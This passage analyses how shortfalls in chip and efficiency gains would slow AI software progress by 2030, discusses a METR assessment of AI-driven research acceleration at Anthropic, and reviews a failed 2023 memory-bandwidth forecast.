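If researchers had half the computing power they would have on present trends, software would improve 27% more slowly. If spending keeps growing 1.7-fold a year, losing the transistor gains would slow software progress in 2030 by about 16%, and losing all efficiency gains would slow it by about half. These reductions come on top of the direct effect of smaller training runs.

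The exponents and the evidence behind them are uncertain. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, attributed 80% of the recent acceleration in the company's research to AI. Tadepalli argues that Anthropic would have expanded its research computing power at the same time, which reduces AI's share to less than half. Outsiders can't easily settle this, because Anthropic removed from the published report most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

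In the model, software progress also depends more on the supply of chips as AI does more of the research, because AI agents, unlike human researchers, need accelerators to run. If agents did all the research and their number rose in proportion to computing power, computing power would count in both terms of the model, and the exponents would add up to 1. Software progress would then slow by the same percentage as the shortfall in computing power, so the 2030 loss from missing transistor gains would double from 16% to 32%.

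Forecasts of this kind have a poor record. In 2023 Constantin estimated that training computation could grow only threefold by 2030 if memory bandwidth kept growing slowly and developers refused to let memory transfers take more than twice as long as they did then. Constantin said this would look like "getting GPT-5 in 2040". OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, and by then Grok 4 had used roughly 25 times as much computation as GPT-4. The forecast treated memory bandwidth as a fixed supply, but every added accelerator comes with its own memory, and high-bandwidth memory improved much faster than the ordinary kind. Constantin had listed both better memory and more efficient algorithms as reasons the limit might not hold.
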